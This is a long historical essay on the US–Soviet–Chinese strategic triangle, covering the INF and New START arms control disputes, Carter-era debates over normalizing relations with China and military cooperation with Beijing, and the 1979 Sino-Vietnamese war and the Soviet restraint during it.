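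Moscow at once brought up the British and French forces again. In December 1982 Yuri Andropov, Brezhnev's successor, offered to cut Soviet missiles in Europe to 162, exactly the British and French total: 64 British missiles on submarines, 80 French missiles on submarines, and 18 French missiles on land. The offer left no room for any American missiles. It also matched the two sides in missiles but not in warheads, since 162 SS-20s carried 486 warheads, while most French missiles carried one each. Washington rejected the offer, as did Britain and France, which said that their forces were a last resort and not a bargaining chip in somebody else's talks.

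Another flaw in a limit that covered only Europe was that Moscow could meet it by moving missiles to Siberia. Soviet officials suggested in early 1983 that it might, and Japan protested. At the Williamsburg summit of industrial countries that May, Prime Minister Yasuhiro Nakasone got the other leaders to declare that their security was indivisible and that they should approach it globally. China, which was talking to Moscow again by then, also demanded cuts in Asia. Neither country took part in the Geneva talks, but Washington did not want to make Western Europe safer at Japan's expense. Washington also had a selfish reason to object, because Moscow could move the missiles back west in a crisis.

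The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, when the first American missiles arrived in Europe, and negotiations resumed in 1985. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev and President Reagan agreed to remove both sides' intermediate-range missiles from Europe. Each side would keep 100 warheads on such missiles elsewhere, the Soviet Union in Asia and the United States on its own territory. Gorbachev had also stopped insisting on compensation for British and French nuclear forces.

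A cap of 100 warheads in Asia would have cut the number of SS-20s there from about 170 to 33, but Japan and China would still have been within range of Soviet missiles that Europeans no longer faced. The cap would also have been hard to verify. If Moscow could lawfully keep some SS-20s, along with the crews and factories to support them, inspectors who found one would have had to work out whether it exceeded the limit, whereas under a complete ban any SS-20 would have been a violation.

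In July 1987 Gorbachev gave up the 100 warheads. He told an Indonesian newspaper that he was taking the concerns of Asian countries into account. This was probably part of his reason, since he was trying to repair relations with China. But he also benefited because the United States lost the right to keep 100 warheads of its own, perhaps in Alaska, close to Soviet territory. Eliminating the warheads made verification simpler, which appealed to both sides.

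The last difficulty over a third country involved West Germany, which owned 72 Pershing 1A missiles whose warheads the United States held. Moscow wanted the missiles eliminated, and Washington refused to bargain over an ally's weapons. In August 1987 Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to scrap them once the two powers had carried out their treaty. The treaty did not mention the missiles, but West Germany did scrap them.

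Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, anywhere in the world, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them. The treaty also removed the threat of Soviet SS-20s to China, which, like Britain and France, gave up none of its own missiles.

China's freedom from the treaty's limits later became an argument against it. In 2017 the head of American forces in the Pacific told Congress that about 95 per cent of China's land-based missiles would have violated the treaty if China had been a member. The United States withdrew in August 2019. The main reason it gave was that Russia had deployed a forbidden missile, but American officials also complained that the treaty restricted American forces in Asia.

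### Who should join the next treaty

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, though Russia had suspended inspections and data exchanges in 2023. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. When the treaty ran out, President Donald Trump called instead for a new and modernized one.

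The United States wants China to join nuclear arms control talks. In June 2020, the first Trump administration's negotiators in Vienna set out Chinese flags in front of empty chairs and published a photograph. In February 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that real arms control was impossible without China because its arsenal was large and growing fast. Russia has responded that if the talks expand, Britain and France must join them. Putin had already complained about British and French arsenals when he suspended Russia's participation in New START in 2023.

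Both demands rest on adding third powers' warheads to the main rival's. If the limit stayed at 1,550 warheads, Russia could point to roughly 500 British and French warheads on top of the American ones, and the United States to more than 600 Chinese warheads on top of the Russian ones. These figures are total stockpiles, so they overstate what the three smaller powers have deployed. Matching those stockpiles in full would take Russia to about 2,050 warheads and the United States to about 2,150, and trying to match two rivals at once could set off an endless arms race.

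China refuses to join nuclear arms control talks with the United States and Russia. After New START expired, its foreign ministry repeated that Chinese nuclear forces were not on the same scale as theirs, and that China would not take part in disarmament talks at this stage. In 2020 Fu Cong, then its chief arms control official, said China would be happy to join if the United States came down to China's level. Britain and France have long made much the same argument about size.

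The argument is self-serving, but the problem is real. An equal ceiling of 1,550 warheads for all three powers would let China more than double its stockpile, while a lower ceiling for China alone would write its inferiority into the treaty. Japan accepted a similar limit on its battleships in 1922, came to resent it, and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. China would also find inspections harder to accept than the other two powers would, because its smaller force depends more on concealment.

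China would rather discuss how states may use nuclear weapons than how many they may have. In 2024 it proposed that the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty promise not to use nuclear weapons first against one another. The United States doubts such promises because nobody can verify them. The two countries held arms control talks in November 2023, but China suspended the talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

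## Carter's use of China against the Soviet Union in policy papers

When Jimmy Carter became president in January 1977, the United States had been the pivot of the triangle for almost five years but still had no diplomatic relations with Beijing. His advisers disagreed about whether to use closer ties with China to put pressure on Moscow, which commentators called playing the "China card". The State Department has published many of their secret memoranda, which are good evidence of what each adviser expected the Soviet Union to do. But censors removed much of the material on intelligence cooperation with China, so accounts of it come mostly from journalists and memoirs.

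### What Carter's advisers expected

Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, doubted that détente would last. According to the State Department's *Preface* to its volume on Carter's China policy, he thought a partnership with China would make Soviet leaders feel less secure and so behave better. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance opposed any approach to China that would damage détente, which he saw as the best hope for peace.

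The Pentagon was divided. Defence Secretary Harold Brown supported Brzezinski, partly because he wanted to prevent a new Sino-Soviet alliance. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were more sceptical, worrying about Taiwan's security and whether other allies would still trust American promises.

In early 1978 Soviet advisers and Cuban troops were helping Ethiopia fight Somalia in the Horn of Africa. That February, Brzezinski complained to Oksenberg, the China specialist on his staff, that the administration had not managed the triangle well and could end the year on worse terms with both the Soviet Union and China (*Memorandum for the Record by Michel Oksenberg*, 1978). When Brzezinski told Carter that the United States had neglected China out of excessive sensitivity to the Soviets, Carter wrote "no" in the margin.

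In a *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Brown to President Carter*, Brown proposed opening talks with China in response to Soviet intervention in Africa. He rejected slowing the arms talks with Moscow because the United States wanted a treaty as much as the Soviets did. He argued that talks with Beijing would hurt Moscow more than Washington and might discourage the Soviets from intervening in more dangerous places. He reported that Vance thought talks with China could be dangerous, since relations with Moscow were already fragile and getting worse.

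By December 1979, Carter's advisers were arguing about military ties with China. Vance wrote in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* that China was useful because it was a powerful country on the Soviet border that might one day cooperate militarily with the United States. He argued that this possibility helped to deter Moscow, but that actual cooperation was more likely to produce "strategic claustrophobia and irrationality" than moderation.

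Brown replied that ambiguity was useful, but that Washington needed some modest cooperation with China to show Moscow how much more it could do. How far the cooperation went would then depend on Soviet conduct. Both men wanted to deter Moscow with the prospect of cooperation with China, but they disagreed about whether it had to begin for the threat to be believable.

In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*, Brzezinski (1979) denied that he wanted to play the China card. He said that there were many such cards and that the relationship with China had lasting value of its own. He compared the Soviet Union to Germany before the First World War, which feared encirclement and responded so clumsily that it drove its neighbours into alliance. The comparison supports Vance's position at least as well as Brzezinski's, because Germany's fear of encirclement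 helped to cause a war.

The published memoranda contain little about what the government's Soviet specialists thought, so the press is a better source here. Time's *Carter's China deal may cause more trouble than he expected* reported that several veteran State Department diplomats had expected Brezhnev to react to the recognition of China.

### The bargain over Taiwan

Brzezinski visited Beijing from 20 to 23 May 1978. According to a later recollection published by the State Department, he had needed the support of the vice president and Brown because Vance was not enthusiastic about the trip. In Beijing he defended the arms talks in detail and gave the Chinese a glimpse of new American weapons technology. Afterwards Oksenberg (1978) warned in *NSC internal memo, Michel Oksenberg to Zbigniew Brzezinski, May 25, 1978* that the improved mood depended partly on Chinese hopes that the United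 States would stand up to Moscow.

China had set three conditions for diplomatic relations. The United States had to break relations with the government on Taiwan, end their defence treaty and withdraw its forces from the island. Carter's instructions for the trip accepted all three, as Oksenberg noted later that year in *Memorandum From Michel Oksenberg of the National Security Council Staff*. The two governments had still not settled whether Washington could go on selling arms to Taiwan, or whether Beijing would promise not to take the island by force.

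Brzezinski told Carter that China was in effect letting Washington choose between continuing to sell arms to Taiwan without a Chinese statement of peaceful intent and stopping the sales to get the statement. Premier Hua Guofeng said that having both would lead to "two Chinas". No Chinese leader had openly accepted the sales, but Brzezinski inferred acceptance from Hua's apparent understanding that "full commercial relations" with Taiwan would include weapons. Leonard Woodcock, the American envoy in Beijing, drew the same conclusion and added that nobody could say so explicitly.

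Woodcock then negotiated in secret, exchanging messages with Washington that only a few senior officials could read. In mid-December Deng Xiaoping, by then the most powerful Chinese leader, objected strongly when he learned that Washington would resume arms sales to Taiwan after a one-year pause, but he decided to go ahead. On 15 December the two governments announced that they would normalize relations on 1 January 1979. Under the terms given in *China-U.S. Relations* (Sutter, 1981), the United States would break relations with Taiwan the same day and end their defence treaty a year later.

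Neither government had changed its mind about arms for Taiwan. They had been able to reach an agreement because its terms were vague, so each could later feel cheated. In April 1979 Carter signed the Taiwan Relations Act, which Congress had passed by large majorities. The act made it American policy to provide Taiwan with defensive arms, and Beijing protested.

### Whether the announcement delayed SALT II

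SALT II was meant to turn the limits agreed at Vladivostok in 1974 into a binding treaty. In late 1978, Vance wrote in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* that Washington might both complete the treaty and normalize relations with China within a month or two. He met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, in Geneva on 21 December, six days after the announcement of normalization with China. They did not finish the treaty, and Carter and Brezhnev did not sign it until 18 June 1979.

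According to the State Department's account, Vance himself had proposed a mid-December announcement, although Brzezinski often gets the blame for the timing. Vance had also wanted to normalize relations before the Senate debated SALT II. In his memoirs, however, he wrote that he had expected an announcement on 1 January and was surprised when the White House brought it forward. Both accounts could be true if the planned announcement had been postponed during the autumn.

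Time reported two explanations for the Soviet delay. Some officials said Moscow was bargaining because it sensed that the Americans were eager for a treaty. Others, especially at the State Department, blamed the opening to China. The magazine noted that supporters of normalization understandably played down its effect, but that diplomats who had warned against it also had a motive to exaggerate. In January 1979 Time reported that Carter and Brzezinski both accepted that the announcement of normalization, together with Deng's coming visit to Washington, had led Moscow to stall. Their view carries more weight because this was awkward for Brzezinski to admit.

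Moscow was already worried about China before the announcement. A NATO (1979) committee meeting record mentions two letters from Brezhnev to Italy's prime minister about selling arms and technology to China, dated early December and 27 December. In June 1978, according to NZPA's *U.S., China thaw*, American officials had told reporters that Washington would look sympathetically on Chinese purchases of West European military equipment. Soviet leaders may have minded those weapons more than the exchange of ambassadors.

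China can plausibly explain a delay of some weeks, perhaps two or three months. Brezhnev had little reason to hold a summit around the time of Deng's visit, which ended in early February. Later that month China attacked Vietnam, a Soviet ally, after Deng had told Carter of the plan. But the negotiators still disagreed about cruise missiles and about how far each side could encode the signals from its missile tests. These problems would probably have taken until spring to resolve even if Washington had never recognized Beijing.

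The delay may have affected SALT II's ratification, because an earlier signing would have given the Senate more time before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Carter's advisers met on 2 January 1980, after the invasion, and Brzezinski (1980) recorded the decision to leave the treaty on the Senate's calendar without seeking a vote. Nobody knows whether two-thirds of the senators would have approved it.

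### Listening to Soviet missile tests from Xinjiang

During a test flight, a missile radios back data on its performance, such as its speed and fuel use. Two American listening posts in northern Iran had recorded these signals from missiles launched from Tyuratam, in Soviet Kazakhstan. The United States lost both posts to the Iranian revolution in early 1979, just as Carter needed to convince senators that he could check Soviet compliance with SALT II.

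The replacement became public in June 1981, when NBC and then *The New York Times* reported that the United States and China were jointly tracking Soviet missile tests from Xinjiang. Later accounts place the two stations at Qitai and Korla. The CIA supplied the equipment and trained the Chinese technicians who operated it, and both governments received the data. The stations monitored launches from Tyuratam and tests at Sary Shagan, where the Soviet Union worked on missile defences.

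Accounts differ on when China agreed to the monitoring stations. In April 1979 Deng told visiting American senators that China might accept American monitoring equipment if Chinese personnel ran it. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, wrote in his memoirs that he went to Beijing at the end of 1980 with the agency's director, Stansfield Turner, for secret talks on intelligence cooperation. The stations were working by 1980 according to some accounts, and from 1981 according to others.

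The declassified papers contain hints of the stations but never mention them. In early July 1979, Brzezinski told Carter that he had repeated to China an American proposal, the subject of which is censored. He doubted that Beijing would accept and thought Washington would have to hint that saying yes would open the way to limited security cooperation. In September, Oksenberg described plans for a small secret group whose members would include Frank Carlucci, the CIA's deputy director, and Bobby Inman, who ran the National Security Agency, the American eavesdropping service. A footnote to Brown's *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Brown to Secretary of State Vance* quotes this plan, again without the group's main subject. Brown's list of unfinished business after his January 1980 visit to Beijing begins with three more censored lines.

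If all these censored passages concern the listening stations, China had not given its final agreement by July 1979, and the two sides were still working out the arrangement six months later. That would fit a start in late 1980. But the uncensored part of Oksenberg's description mentions maps, so the group may have been discussing satellite photographs or some other exchange.

The United States needed to follow Soviet missile tests, and cooperating let China learn about missiles that might one day be fired at it. Deng told Brown in January 1980 that agreements with Moscow were of little value, even though his government was helping, or would soon help, Washington verify one.

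### Military sales and Afghanistan

The United States was selling China technology with military uses before Carter took office. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The "China Card"*, the Ford administration had approved two advanced computers for Beijing. In June 1978 Carter's officials approved an infra-red scanner for aerial surveys. According to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. to sell advanced equipment to China*, they told reporters that they would refuse to sell it to the Soviet Union because Moscow had the electronics to use the scanner's data for military purposes and Beijing did not.

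The administration publicly promised to be even-handed, and it planned Brown's trip to Beijing partly as a counterpart to its new contacts with the Soviet military, according to *Memorandum From Vice President Mondale to President Carter*. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan changed Carter's mind, and on 2 January 1980 he decided to seek closer military cooperation with China, over the objections of Vance and Brown. Brown had argued for using the prospect of cooperation to restrain Moscow, but he was more cautious about actually cooperating.

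Officials at the same meeting agreed to favour China over the Soviet Union in COCOM, the committee in which Western countries and Japan coordinated their controls on exports to Communist states. They also agreed not to announce this. A few days later Brown told Deng that the United States would not sell "arms" but would consider selling "military equipment", such as warning radar. The State Department record gives the Chinese words for both terms, so that each side would understand the distinction. Deng thought the range of technology on offer was too narrow. He said he would no longer mention buying F-15 or F-16 fighters.

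China could not have bought much anyway. The CIA's *Prospects for US Sales of Defense Related Equipment to China* reported that Chinese economic planners wanted to limit weapons purchases and that the army was filling only its most serious gaps. The agency also expected Moscow to treat even a modest sale as "proof" of an alliance, so each sale risked doing more to alarm the Soviets than to strengthen China.

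Alexander Haig, President Reagan's first secretary of state, announced in Beijing in June 1981 that the United States would consider selling weapons as well. *Structural Dissonance*, a history of the defence relationship, credits Haig and Brzezinski with pressing sceptics in the American defence bureaucracy, whose resistance had faded by the mid-1980s. Washington opened government-to-government sales to China in 1984 and then agreed to supply anti-submarine torpedoes, radars that locate enemy guns, electronics for Chinese F-8 fighters, and equipment for making artillery shells. The fighter project was the largest, at roughly half a billion dollars. The sales were small for an army of several million, and the United States suspended them after the Tiananmen crackdown in June 1989.

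Cooperation over Afghanistan began faster. According to the State Department, Vice Premier Geng Biao told Brown in January 1980 that China would send Afghan resistance groups limited quantities of small arms, medicine, clothing and quilts through Pakistan. He was also willing to let American supplies for Pakistan cross Chinese airspace if the aid was more than symbolic. Deng wanted to turn Afghanistan into a "quagmire" for the Soviet army. Brown said that Washington intended the same but had to keep it confidential.

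These conversations show what the two governments planned but not how much they delivered. Journalists and former officials later described large CIA purchases of Chinese weapons for the resistance. The purchases suited both sides because Chinese copies of Soviet weapons were cheap and did not obviously come from the United States.

### The predictions and what happened

| Adviser | Predicted Soviet response | What happened |
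|---|---|---|
| Brzezinski | Fear of a Sino-American partnership would make Moscow more restrained | Moscow went on backing Cuban forces in Africa and then invaded Afghanistan |
| Brown | The prospect of military cooperation would discourage new interventions | The prospect was visible in 1979 and did not prevent the invasion |
| Vance | Real military ties would make Moscow frightened and irrational | Washington had barely begun such ties when Moscow invaded |
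| Soviet specialists at the State Department | Brezhnev would react to normalization | SALT II stalled, but Brezhnev signed it six months later |

Brown was right that closer ties with China would get Moscow's attention. When Carter and Brezhnev met in Vienna to sign SALT II, Brezhnev warned against using Chinese hostility to harm the Soviet Union. Carter wrote in his memoirs that China was "obviously the centerpiece" of the presentation. Brezhnev also proposed that the two countries pledge to resist together any third country that attacked either of them. This resembled an offer Soviet negotiators had made in 1970, so nine years of American dealings with Beijing had not ended Moscow's hope of an understanding against China.

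Moscow's worry did not make it more cautious elsewhere. A few weeks after Vienna, Brzezinski told Carter that Soviet leaders had given no sign of restraining Cuba. He concluded that the United States should consider a limited security arrangement with China if this continued. This reasoning made his theory hard to disprove, because he expected closer ties with China to restrain the Soviets, but took any lack of restraint as a reason for even closer ties.

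The invasion of Afghanistan does not prove Vance right either. Soviet leaders decided on it in mid-December 1979, when American military ties with China were still mostly talk. They mainly feared that the Communist government in Kabul would collapse or turn to the West. Fear of encirclement may have contributed, but Moscow would have had strong reasons to invade without it. The invasion also weakens Vance and Brown's shared view that the mere possibility of Sino-American military cooperation restrained Moscow. That possibility may have restrained Moscow in places where Soviet leaders cared less about the outcome.

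### Partners without a treaty

The United States and China had no defence treaty and did not guarantee each other's security. In January 1980, Brown reported in *Telegram From Secretary of Defense Harold Brown to President Carter* that the Chinese had not answered his suggestion of a hot line and did not want to discuss visits by American warships. They also resisted his request to support United Nations sanctions on Iran, which was holding American diplomats hostage, although he had spent more time on this with China's top leaders than on any other subject. China did not take part in the vote on sanctions. Brown thought that Beijing wanted to keep its options open, even with Moscow.

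Washington was cautious too, and sold China no weapons while Carter was president. Taiwan remained an obstacle to closer ties. According to Brown, Geng Biao warned that China could not accept American arms sales to the island in the long term. In a May 1980 briefing quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Brzezinski warned Carter that the Soviet Union and Vietnam were trying to split the United States from China.

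Lasater (1984), in *The Limits to U.S.-China Strategic Cooperation*, reported that Pentagon planners later issued guidance portraying China as an American ally in a possible war over the Persian Gulf. Around the same time, the American command in the Pacific observed that Beijing was increasingly stressing its independence from both superpowers, according to records described by the Nautilus Institute. China had never promised to fight, so the planners had less reason to count on its help than the guidance implied.

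China and the United States worked together to monitor Soviet missiles and arm Afghans, and each hoped the other would keep Soviet forces busy. This was much less than the alliance Brezhnev feared. Until April 1980, China's only formal great-power ally was still the Soviet Union, because their 1950 treaty had not yet expired.

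## China's 1979 war with Vietnam as a test of Soviet commitments

China invaded Vietnam on 17 February 1979, fifteen weeks after Vietnam had signed a treaty with the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union did not go to war with China in response. The invasion was the closest the strategic triangle came to testing whether one nuclear power would fight another for a treaty ally.

### What Moscow had promised

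Article 6 of the *Treaty of Friendship and Cooperation* (1978), as printed in "The World and Japan" Database, required the two countries to "immediately consult each other" if either was attacked or threatened with attack. They would consult to remove the threat and then take "appropriate and effective measures". The treaty had a 25-year term and declared that it was not directed against any third country.

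The clause obliged both sides to act as well as consult, though commentators often describe it as a promise only to consult. It left open how they should act, so sending a shipment of rifles might have satisfied it as well as going to war. The German scholar Weggel, in *Die Sowjetunion und Vietnam*, read it as an assistance clause, but it was vaguer than the promise of military help in the Sino-Soviet treaty of 1950. Vietnam later proposed the same wording for its own treaty with Mongolia, according to a record in the UMD Digital Archive.

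Luu and Vu (2026), in *The Soviet Union in the Sino-Vietnamese Strategic Triangle (1975–1979)*, argue that Moscow was deliberately vague because it wanted influence in Vietnam without being drawn into a war with China. This is plausible, but Soviet archives are only partly open, so the argument is largely inferred from what Moscow later did.

On 25 December 1978 Vietnam invaded Cambodia. Cambodia's Khmer Rouge government, led by Pol Pot, had China's support and had repeatedly raided Vietnamese territory. Vietnamese troops took the capital, Phnom Penh, within two weeks. Beijing assumed that Moscow was behind the invasion, though Western historians have found no evidence that the Soviet Union took part in the decision.

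### Why Chinese leaders thought they could attack

China's planning began before either the treaty or the invasion of Cambodia. *Deng Xiaoping and China's Decision to go to War with Vietnam* (Zhang, 2010) traces it to a September 1978 General Staff meeting about clashes on the Vietnamese border, where officers considered wiping out a single Vietnamese regiment. The plan therefore did not start out as a test of Soviet promises, but by 7 December, when the party's Central Military Commission approved a limited war, the Soviet reaction had become a major worry.

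The General Staff considered three possible Soviet responses. Moscow could launch a large invasion and strike at Beijing, send armed exiles from ethnic minorities to raid Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia, or start skirmishes along the border. The staff thought two-thirds of the Soviet divisions facing China were undermanned. A large invasion would force Moscow to bring troops from Europe and then worry about how the United States might react.

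American officials expected Soviet strength to deter China more than it did. *Memorandum From Fritz Ermarth of the National Security Council Staff* reports that a planning group agreed on 16 January that China would suffer "a drubbing" in almost any direct clash with the Soviet Union. The group thought that China's leaders knew this and that it was a major deterrent to attacking Vietnam. China's leaders may well have known it, but they did not expect a short attack on Vietnam to lead to such a clash.

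### Deng's notice to Carter

Deng Xiaoping visited Washington at the end of January, four weeks after China and the United States normalized relations. On 29 January he told Carter in the Oval Office that China meant to give Vietnam an "appropriate limited lesson". He said China would hold out even in the worst case, a Soviet attack, and asked only for "moral support". According to a transcript quoted by Asia Times, he thought Moscow would have to react but did not expect a large reaction.

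The next morning Carter read Deng a handwritten reply, according to source notes in the State Department's *January–September 1979*. By Zhang's account, Carter argued that a short punitive war would not get Vietnam out of Cambodia, might drag China into a quagmire and would damage its image as a peaceful country. Deng answered that China had to punish Vietnam and would do it quickly. Carter clearly advised against the war but did not threaten any penalty.

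On 15 February China's ambassador, Chai Zemin, delivered a further message, *Oral Message From Chinese Vice Premier Deng Xiaoping to President Carter* (Deng, 1979). Deng said China was about to begin an operation "restricted and limited in scope", and hoped for American understanding and support.

According to the State Department's *Record of a National Security Council Meeting* from 16 February, Carter planned to send Brezhnev a message to show that the United States had not colluded with China. At the same meeting he decided to keep Deng's notice secret, said he felt more sympathy for the Chinese, and regretted that they had told him at all.

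Three days later Carter's advisers debated whether Treasury Secretary Michael Blumenthal should still visit Beijing. Vance wanted to wait a week because the visit might look like support for the invasion. Carter wrote "He should go as scheduled" on the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*.

In his letter of 18 February, which Brzezinski relayed to Carter in *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*, Brezhnev pointed out that the attack had come soon after Deng's trip and asked, "is this a simple coincidence?" Soviet suspicion of a Sino-American partnership therefore gave China some protection without Washington's consent, as the four marshals had foreseen in 1969.

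In March, Deng told his party that the Americans had objected to the war only as a formality. He said that they had spoken differently "in private" and had supplied intelligence showing that none of the 54 Soviet divisions on the border was at full strength. But he was defending himself to colleagues after a war with heavy losses, and 54 was the Chinese staff's own count from December, whereas the CIA counted 44. The Americans may have told him something about Soviet readiness, but his account is poor evidence that they approved of the war.

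### A limited war

Chinese troops attacked at dawn along the whole 1,300 km border. The CIA's *VN-PRC-USSR-Kampuchea* (1979), a set of notes for the agency's director, estimates that China massed more than 400,000 men and sent perhaps 130,000 of them into Vietnam. They advanced up to 50 km and on 2 March took Lang Son, a provincial capital on the road to Hanoi. On 5 March China announced that it was withdrawing, and its troops had left by 16 March.

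China limited the risk of Soviet intervention in several ways:

- **Length and depth.** The Politburo had decided beforehand that the army would stop after taking Lang Son and Cao Bang, whatever happened on the battlefield. China said from the start that the fighting would be brief.
- **No air war.** China moved 600 to 700 aircraft close to Vietnam, but neither side used its air force for anything except reconnaissance.
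- **The northern border.** China reinforced the north, put its air defences in the north-east on alert and began moving civilians out of parts of Xinjiang, perhaps as many as a million.

China's decision to keep its aircraft out of the fighting was only partly restraint, since it avoided a defeat as well as an escalation. The CIA doubted that China could win control of the air near Hanoi, because Vietnam had better-trained pilots, coordinated radar and air-to-air missiles. The evacuations, however, were slow and very expensive, which suggests that Chinese leaders took the threat of a Soviet attack seriously.

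Some observers have also explained the date by the weather. They argue that China had to attack before the rains began in April, but late enough that Soviet troops could no longer cross the frozen border rivers. The point about the ice is doubtful, because soldiers had walked across the frozen Ussuri on 2 March 1969, later in the year than the 1979 attack. Zhang gives a simpler explanation, that the army was not ready. It was supposed to be ready by 10 January, but a general who inspected it was so appalled that he asked for another month.

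Casualty figures vary widely. On 29 March Chai told Brzezinski that China had "annihilated" about 50,000 Vietnamese troops, a word that may include the wounded and captured, and had suffered about 10,000 casualties. The CIA's *Chinese Attack on Vietnam* (1979) puts Vietnamese losses at 34,000 to 45,000 and favours a report that the two sides lost about the same number. If so, China lost three to four and a half times as many as Chai admitted. But the CIA called its information "sketchy", and its analyst misread Chai's 10,000 casualties as 10,000 dead. Hanoi claimed more than 60,000 Chinese casualties.

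### What Moscow did

Three days before the invasion, the CIA's *Alert Memorandum on China-Vietnam-USSR* (1979) put the chance of a Chinese attack at 60 per cent and predicted how Moscow would respond.

| Chinese attack | Expected Soviet response |
|---|---|
| Small and shallow | Consultations under the treaty, visible arms deliveries, strong warnings |
| Deep enough to begin threatening Hanoi | More aid, and perhaps military demonstrations on the Chinese border, seizure of river islands or quick raids |
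| Massive attack on Hanoi | Still no deep ground war in China, but perhaps air attacks |

The invasion was larger than the one in the table's first row, but the Soviet response was mostly what that row describes. Moscow demanded that China withdraw, and Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the Soviet Union "cannot remain indifferent". The Soviets sent Vietnam MiG-21 fighters and anti-aircraft missiles, and Soviet transport planes carried Vietnamese loads around the country. Five or six Soviet warships called at Danang in the week of 4 March, the first such visits to Vietnam that the CIA knew of. According to the Nautilus Institute's *1979 CINCPAC China Assessment* (2000), long-range bombers also flew south. Moscow had stepped up its reconnaissance before the invasion, though it is unclear how much of the intelligence it gave to Hanoi.

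The evidence about the Far East is thinner. On 9 February Mikhail Kapitsa, who ran the Soviet foreign ministry's Far Eastern department, told a Mongolian official that forces in the region were receiving "special orders". Luu and Vu write that Moscow mobilized troops along the border, and Russian accounts describe very large exercises there and in Mongolia in mid-March, after China had announced its withdrawal. The CIA's partly redacted notes mention only "unusual Soviet local movements" near north-east China.

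Moscow did not send combat troops to Vietnam, cross the Chinese border or set China a deadline. It also avoided committing itself beforehand. A week before the invasion, an authoritative *Pravda* article on the Chinese build-up did not mention the Soviet treaty with Vietnam.

### Why Moscow held back

The treaty's wording let Moscow stay out of the war without breaking its promise, but it doesn't explain why Moscow wanted to stay out. If Soviet leaders had wanted to fight, they could have called an attack on China an "effective measure".

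Distance doesn't fully explain Soviet restraint either. History Answers' *On This Day*, a popular account, says that the Soviet Union was too far away to support Vietnam directly. That is a good reason not to send an army to Hanoi, but the Soviet Union also had a long border with China, where the CIA thought it could move with little or no warning.

Fear of a wider war better explains Soviet restraint on China's northern border. The CIA believed Moscow wanted to avoid a long ground war in China, and such a war would have weakened the Soviet position in Europe. But this fear would not have ruled out a raid or the seizure of an island, which the agency had considered possible.

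The arms talks gave Moscow another reason for restraint. SALT II was nearly finished, and the CIA thought Brezhnev was suggesting that an early agreement mattered more at the time than intervening in the war. Soviet leaders would have wanted Washington to hear this, so the suggestion may overstate how much the treaty affected them.

The best explanation for Soviet restraint is that Vietnam did not need rescuing. In the UMD Digital Archive's *Mongolian Record of Conversation with Soviet Officials in Moscow, February 1979* (1979), Kapitsa predicted a single Chinese strike 20 to 30 km deep, like the 1962 attack on India. According to the State Department record, Dobrynin told American officials in late February that he expected the Vietnamese to stop the advance. He said that Hanoi had not publicly asked for Soviet action, but that Moscow might have to respond if Hanoi did ask and the Chinese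 kept advancing. Vietnam had initially held back the regular divisions around Hanoi, so even the loss of Lang Son did not threaten its survival.

Both men made these remarks before the outcome was known, which makes them better evidence than memoirs. But they were speaking to foreigners, and no record of the Politburo's discussion is available to check their remarks against. With Hanoi safe, Moscow had little to gain by intervening, and even a moderate fear of war or concern for SALT II would have kept it out.

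### Who gained

China did not get Vietnam out of Cambodia, where Vietnamese troops stayed for another ten years. Elleman (1996), in *Sino-Soviet Relations and the February 1979 Sino-Vietnamese Conflict*, quotes the political scientist Gerald Segal's verdict that China also failed to end the border clashes or "cast doubt on the strength of the Soviet power", but disputes his view that the policy failed. In December 1979 Vietnam's premier, Pham Van Dong, boasted to a visiting Mongolian leader that Vietnam had taught China a lesson, according to ChinaFile's *'We're Very Sexy People'*.

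The CIA's notes of April 1979 give a more favorable account of China's results. As many as 30,000 Vietnamese troops had left Cambodia for the north, which helped the Khmer Rouge survive as a guerrilla army. Vietnam had to keep large forces on the Chinese border in case of another attack. Many in South-East Asia thought Moscow had backed down. Segal seems too harsh on this last point, since China had invaded a Soviet ally and withdrawn without Moscow using force against it.

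The Soviet Union gained the use of Cam Ranh Bay, a deep-water port that the Americans had built up during the Vietnam War. Luu and Vu list Soviet access to the bay among the reasons China felt encircled before the war. The CIA's record of ship visits suggests that the access was more a result of the attack than a cause of it, although Beijing may well have expected it. Hanoi was still withholding full base rights in April, but Soviet ships and aircraft used the port for the rest of the Cold War.

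On 19 February 1979, Carter's advisers discussed warning Moscow that a Soviet base in Vietnam might lead the United States to reconsider its refusal to enter a security relationship with China. Michel Oksenberg, the China specialist, worried in a memorandum published by the State Department that even a small Sino-Soviet clash would show Beijing that its opening to the United States had "bought them little security".

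Moscow probably did best, since it acquired a naval base and lost little. China made its point but suffered many thousands of casualties. Vietnam kept control of Cambodia but became more dependent on the Soviet Union and faced almost a decade of further fighting on its northern border.

### What one case of restraint can show

Vietnam's treaty with one nuclear power, the Soviet Union, did not protect it from invasion by another, China. The war also showed that Moscow would not necessarily fight over a limited attack on Vietnam.

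The Soviet Union's decision to stay out of the fighting in 1979 is weak evidence of what it would have done if China had gone further. Its promise to Vietnam may have been empty. It may also have been serious but limited to saving Hanoi, in which case Moscow would still have stayed out because China stopped well short of the city.

China also planned the attack with the Soviet reaction in mind, which partly explains Soviet restraint. The Soviet-Vietnamese treaty may have deterred China from marching on Hanoi, though it did not prevent a smaller war. But China had other reasons to stop, including its economic plans, the coming rains and the poor state of its army.

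The case also does not transfer easily to other alliances. The United States kept hundreds of thousands of soldiers in Western Europe, so a Soviet invasion there would have killed Americans from the first day. The Soviet Union had no such force in Vietnam in February 1979. Even China could not safely assume that Moscow would show the same restraint again. The CIA warned in April that, with Soviet ships now in Vietnamese ports, Moscow might feel compelled to react more forcefully if the fighting resumed.

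## The end of the triangle in Soviet, Chinese and American records

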